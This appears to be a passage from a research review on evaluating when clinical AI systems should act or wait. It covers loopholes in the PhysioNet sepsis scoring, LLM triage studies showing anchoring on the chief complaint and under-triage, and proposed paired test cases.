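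With these values, an alert six hours before onset earns 1 point more than silence and a false alarm loses 0.05, so the cost ratio is 20 and the action threshold is 0.048. Three hours after onset, an alert earns 2 points more than silence, so the ratio is 40 and the threshold is 0.024. Reyna and colleagues say that a hospital can choose other values and times to match its own priorities.

Suppose a patient's record runs from hour 1 to hour 51 and sepsis begins at hour 48. One program alerts from hour 42 onwards, earning 1 point for that hour and another 4 over the next nine hours. A second program alerts from hour 48 onwards. It loses 3.33 points for raising no alert from hour 43 to hour 47, then earns 0.67. The organizers scaled the total for all patients so that a program that never alerted scored 0 and the best possible program scored 1. The table applies the same scaling to this one patient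 and adds three other alert patterns.

| Hours with an alert | Points | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 51 | 5.00 | 0.86 |
| 48 to 51 | −2.67 | 0.42 |
| 42 only | −9.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 to 51 | 5.75 | 0.90 |
| None | −10.00 | 0 |

The function ranks the first two programs sensibly, but the next two rows show problems. A single alert at the ideal moment scores almost nothing, although it might be all that staff on a real ward need. A developer would therefore get a high score by repeating the alarm every hour, which would worsen alarm fatigue.

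For the patient in the example, an alarm that sounds from admission onwards scores even better than the well-timed one. The function limits the benefit of constant alarms by deducting points for false alarms in other patients. A constant alarm loses 2.5 points on a patient who stays 50 hours without developing sepsis, but scores 15.75 points more than no alarm on the example patient. If all stays were like these two, a constant alarm would score better than no alarm wherever more than about 14% of patients developed sepsis. Many intensive care units have a lower sepsis rate, but a unit with very sick patients could reach it.

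#### Learning the doctors' habits

A program can also score well by detecting that doctors are already worried. Reyna and colleagues defined the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors gave intravenous antibiotics or took blood cultures. For some patients, that moment counts as the onset, and an alert an hour later still earns 0.22 points even though the doctors learn nothing new from it.

The organizers tested for this kind of shortcut by keeping one hospital system's data secret. Programs did much worse there, especially those that had learned how staff at the other hospitals collected data. A conference paper by Reyna, Josef and colleagues, also called *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, reports that the top five teams scored 0.40 to 0.43 at the two hospital systems they had trained on and −0.16 to −0.04 at the unseen one. A program that never raised an alert would have scored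 higher than all five at the unseen system. Mohammad and colleagues found a smaller drop within one hospital, from 0.49 on held-back records to 0.38 on patients who came later.

Ranking patients well did not guarantee good timing either. Programs with a higher AUC usually had a higher timing score at the two familiar hospital systems (correlations of 0.79 and 0.84), but at the unseen system the correlation was only 0.05.

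Some teams tried to game the competition more directly by secretly working together, which would have given them extra attempts. Several supposedly separate entries received exactly the same score, and the organizers disqualified the teams that had colluded. Developers can also legitimately train a program to maximize the score. Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry proved that this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted count of errors, which makes the training straightforward. But a program trained this way also learns any flaws in the scoring function.

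#### Later approaches

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested one sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The model's AUC was 0.67 when the researchers scored every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they scored a single prediction at a fixed time before onset. They favor scoring every hourly prediction because hospitals monitor patients continuously.

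A third method, scoring each patient's highest risk during the stay, gave a result similar to the hourly one. Its serious flaw is that a longer stay gives a patient more chances to cross the alert line by accident. If a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of crossing it in any hour, independently of other hours, he has a 21% chance in one day and an 82% chance in a week. The score therefore partly measures length of stay if patients with and without sepsis stay for different lengths of time.

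A later competition on sepsis in children dropped hourly scoring. Each program makes one prediction on admission, and the organizers compare how many cases the programs catch without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. A program can't raise its score by repeating an alarm, but the score doesn't measure timing. Hong, Choo and colleagues (2024) suggest changing the alert threshold over time, because a model's predicted risk may be lower when sepsis is still many hours away.

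An evaluator can avoid most of the problems with the PhysioNet score by counting a run of repeated alerts as one and ignoring alerts that come after staff have started treatment. Reporting lead times separately from false alarms per shift also helps, because one combined number can hide a bad result on either.

### Models that stop learning after the first complaint

In triage, evidence arrives during a conversation, so a test of timing can reveal that evidence in stages. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models increasingly long portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Language models wrote 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

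The models rated urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They gave a rating after the first four turns, which cover the main complaint, and at four later points. With the complete hospital record, their agreement with the correct level was 0.59 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their scores were lower at every stage of the conversation, and did not improve significantly from the first four turns to the end.

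The researchers then changed the conversations to find out why. Deleting the opening turns changed the models' agreement scores at every later stage, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. The models could still find warning signs in the later turns when asked to list them, but they didn't use them well. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Switching on extended reasoning helped only one small model, and only slightly.

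In another test, the models could commit to a rating at any stage or wait for more of the conversation. Most committed a quarter of the way or halfway through the part after the opening. Three expert clinicians given 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30.

The test did not penalize the clinicians for waiting. In a real emergency department, a more accurate rating may still be worse if it comes five minutes later. Some of the errors have little to do with urgency, because levels 3 to 5 depend mainly on how many kinds of tests and treatment a patient will need. But every model also underestimated the urgency of the most urgent patients at every stage, and timing matters most for those patients.

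Waiting would have little option value for these models, because they were no better at judging urgency after hearing the rest of the conversation.

### ELICITED: asking for evidence and using it

*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested separately whether models can obtain evidence and whether they can use it. It used 4,041 simulated triage conversations, built from emergency department records, in which the patient's information was revealed only in response to questions.

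When 11 models played the clinician, they gathered information at almost the same rate at first, uncovering about 19% of the available facts after two questions and 53% after six. By the tenth question, they had uncovered 58% to 68%, depending on the model. The later answers were useful at least to a simple statistical model used as a check. By the tenth round, it predicted the recorded urgency level correctly in 59% of cases, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level.

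The researchers then gave all 11 models the same completed conversations. Each model rated between 34% and 62% of patients as less urgent than the hospital had. GPT-5.6 did so for 37% and Claude Fable 5 for 41%, although Claude Fable 5 matched the hospital's ratings best overall.

These figures probably overstate dangerous under-triage, because the hospital's ratings are sometimes wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million visits in which 32.2% of patients had the wrong rating, but only 3.3% were rated less urgent than they should have been. When nurses make a mistake, they usually rate the patient as too urgent, so a model that gives a less urgent rating may sometimes be correct.

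Severe under-triage is harder to explain this way. Zhu and colleagues define it as giving a rating of 4 or 5 to a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. Most models that made enough of these errors to analyze were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors. A hospital could try sending low-confidence ratings from those two models to a nurse for review, but with most of the other models this would miss many of the worst mistakes.

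### How concern builds before escalation

An advisor that follows a ward patient for hours can also show whether its concern built gradually or appeared suddenly. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure this. The system it describes turns each hour's readings into a level of concern from 0 to 1 and escalates at 0.6. The decision to escalate comes from fixed formulas, and the language model only writes the notes.

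Suppose one patient's hourly levels are 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65, and another's are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.65. The system escalates both in the fifth hour. The measures differ as follows:

| | Gradual rise | Sudden rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from first passing 0.3 to escalation | 3 | 0 |
| Total concern before escalation | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Largest change in one hour | 0.15 | 0.45 |

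The gradual rise gives a nurse watching the display three hours' warning. The same three hours could also mean that the system was slow to escalate while the patient got worse, so the measure is useful only alongside a deadline. Subaharan and colleagues classify each escalation as early, late or within an acceptable window, but they did not set out to improve its timing.

One study compared a system that used only the current hour with two that also took earlier hours into account. The largest hourly change fell from an average of 0.38 to 0.13 with simple smoothing, and to 0.22 with a version meant to respond quickly to deterioration and slowly to apparent recovery. Smoothing reduces sudden jumps almost by definition. The second version may not work as intended, because its published formula makes it respond faster whenever any of its three inputs falls, and one of these, urgency, falls when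 the patient improves.

The cases were synthetic, so the study can't show whether nurses would respond sooner to a gradual warning. A hospital could test that by showing clinicians the same patients with and without the history of concern.

### Speaking too early in group chats

Timing errors also occur outside medicine. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people in 35 group chats to write messages that an AI assistant could usefully have added, such as hotel prices for a trip. The participants then marked the best place for each message and the range of acceptable places. The researchers gave 15 models the same messages and asked when to post them.

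| | Within at least one participant's acceptable range | Before every participant's range |
|---|---|---|
| Models deciding turn by turn | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders deciding turn by turn | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models shown the whole chat first | 92.7% | – |

Only 1.0% of the models' turn-by-turn choices came too late. This may be partly because the models rarely considered waiting. Those that showed their written reasoning justified posting a message solely by its relevance to the current discussion in 92.8% of cases, and explicitly considered waiting for a better moment in just 0.14%.

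The task itself may explain part of the tendency to speak early. A model could say "yes" only once, and the acceptable range often opened well into the chat. If it opens at turn 25 and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly saying "yes" at each earlier turn, it will speak too early 52% of the time. The outsiders had the same problem. A medical advisor that reconsiders an irreversible action every hour would also have it, so its hourly error rate has to be much lower than it would for a single decision.

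The consequences of acting or waiting are very different in medicine, so this result doesn't predict that medical advisors will act too early. The method for collecting correct answers is more useful. All the participants agreed on a single best place for only 30% of messages, but for 77% there was at least one place that everyone accepted. A panel of clinicians could similarly mark the earliest and latest acceptable times for an action. Unlike the chat participants, who had already seen how the conversation went, clinicians should see each case one hour at a time. Otherwise, they may mark a warning sign as obvious only because they know what happened next.

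### Paired cases for the value of waiting

An advisor may be right to recommend waiting but do so for the wrong reason, such as a preference for always waiting. An evaluator can check for this with pairs of cases about the same patient that differ in one fact affecting the value of waiting. This design is a proposal based on the theory of option value, not an established test. Srirag and colleagues' test is close to it because it let models wait, but it didn't vary whether waiting was worthwhile.

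Suppose the ventilated patient from the worked example has a 25% chance of being unready to breathe on his own. As before, a day's wait costs 1, a further course of ventilation costs 3, and a failed extubation normally costs 10. The table gives the expected costs and the correct advice for each version.

| What changes | First version | Second version | How the advice should move |
|---|---|---|---|
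| Whether an informative test is due | Test tomorrow: wait (2.33, against 2.50 for extubating) | No test: extubate today (2.50, against 3.00 for the further course) | Towards acting now |
| Whether staff can undo the action | Staff can easily replace the tube, so a failure costs only 5: extubate today (1.25, against 2.08 for waiting) | Replacing the tube is difficult, so a failure costs 10: wait (2.33, against 2.50) | Towards waiting |
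| How the user sounds | Calm: wait | Hurried: wait | Not at all |

In the second pair, the test is due in both versions, and the difficulty of replacing the tube is the same today and tomorrow. Otherwise the advisor would have another reason to prefer one day over the other.

In the third pair, the hurried message must not contain new facts. "I'm swamped, just tell me what to do" shouldn't change the decision, although a shorter answer would be sensible. "We need this bed by noon" might change it, because waiting would then harm someone else.

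A fourth pair can show whether the advisor responds to the information a test provides or just to the word "test". In one version, tomorrow's test is informative. In the other, it flags ready and unready patients equally often, so the team should extubate today, as if there were no test.

The prompt should state the 25% probability and the harms, so that a wrong estimate or different priorities can't explain the answer. The evaluator should also run each version many times. If a model recommends waiting in 18 of 20 runs with an informative test due and 17 of 20 without one, the test barely affects its advice. Some options in the table differ little in expected harm, so choosing the worse one would add little harm. A more accurate test would make the better choice in the first pair clearer, because a perfect test would reduce the expected harm of waiting to 1.75.

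A model could pass these pairs and still fail on real cases, where nobody states the probability or points out that a test is coming. The evaluator can make the pairs harder by putting the test in a long list of orders without pointing it out.

### The outcome nobody sees

Hospital records show the outcome of the team's choice but not of the alternative, so nobody can directly observe the last moment when acting would have helped a particular patient. Evaluators have to estimate that moment from other patients, often using the same observational studies whose results conflict on how quickly delay causes harm.

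Successful advice can look like a mistake. Suppose an advisor raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If staff respond and prevent half of those deteriorations, only 20 will appear in the records. An evaluator who counts the remaining alerts as false will report 80 false alarms instead of 60, and the advisor will appear less accurate as staff prevent more deteriorations.

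Simulated patients avoid this problem because the evaluator can run the same case twice, once with immediate action and once with a delay. But the results depend on assumptions about how quickly patients worsen and how well treatment works, which are often the facts in dispute.

A randomized trial makes the groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in deaths or lasting harm to the advice, though the trial doesn't reveal the missing outcome for any one patient either. Researchers can randomly assign some hospital units to receive the advice, as in the CONCERN trial. When acting now and waiting have nearly equal expected harms, researchers can also randomize the timing, as the kidney replacement trials did, and measure how much harm the delay causes.

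Trials are slow and expose patients to the advisor's mistakes, so they should come after the cheaper tests. An advisor that mostly raises alerts after treatment has started, or that changes its advice because a doctor sounds rushed, isn't ready for a trial.
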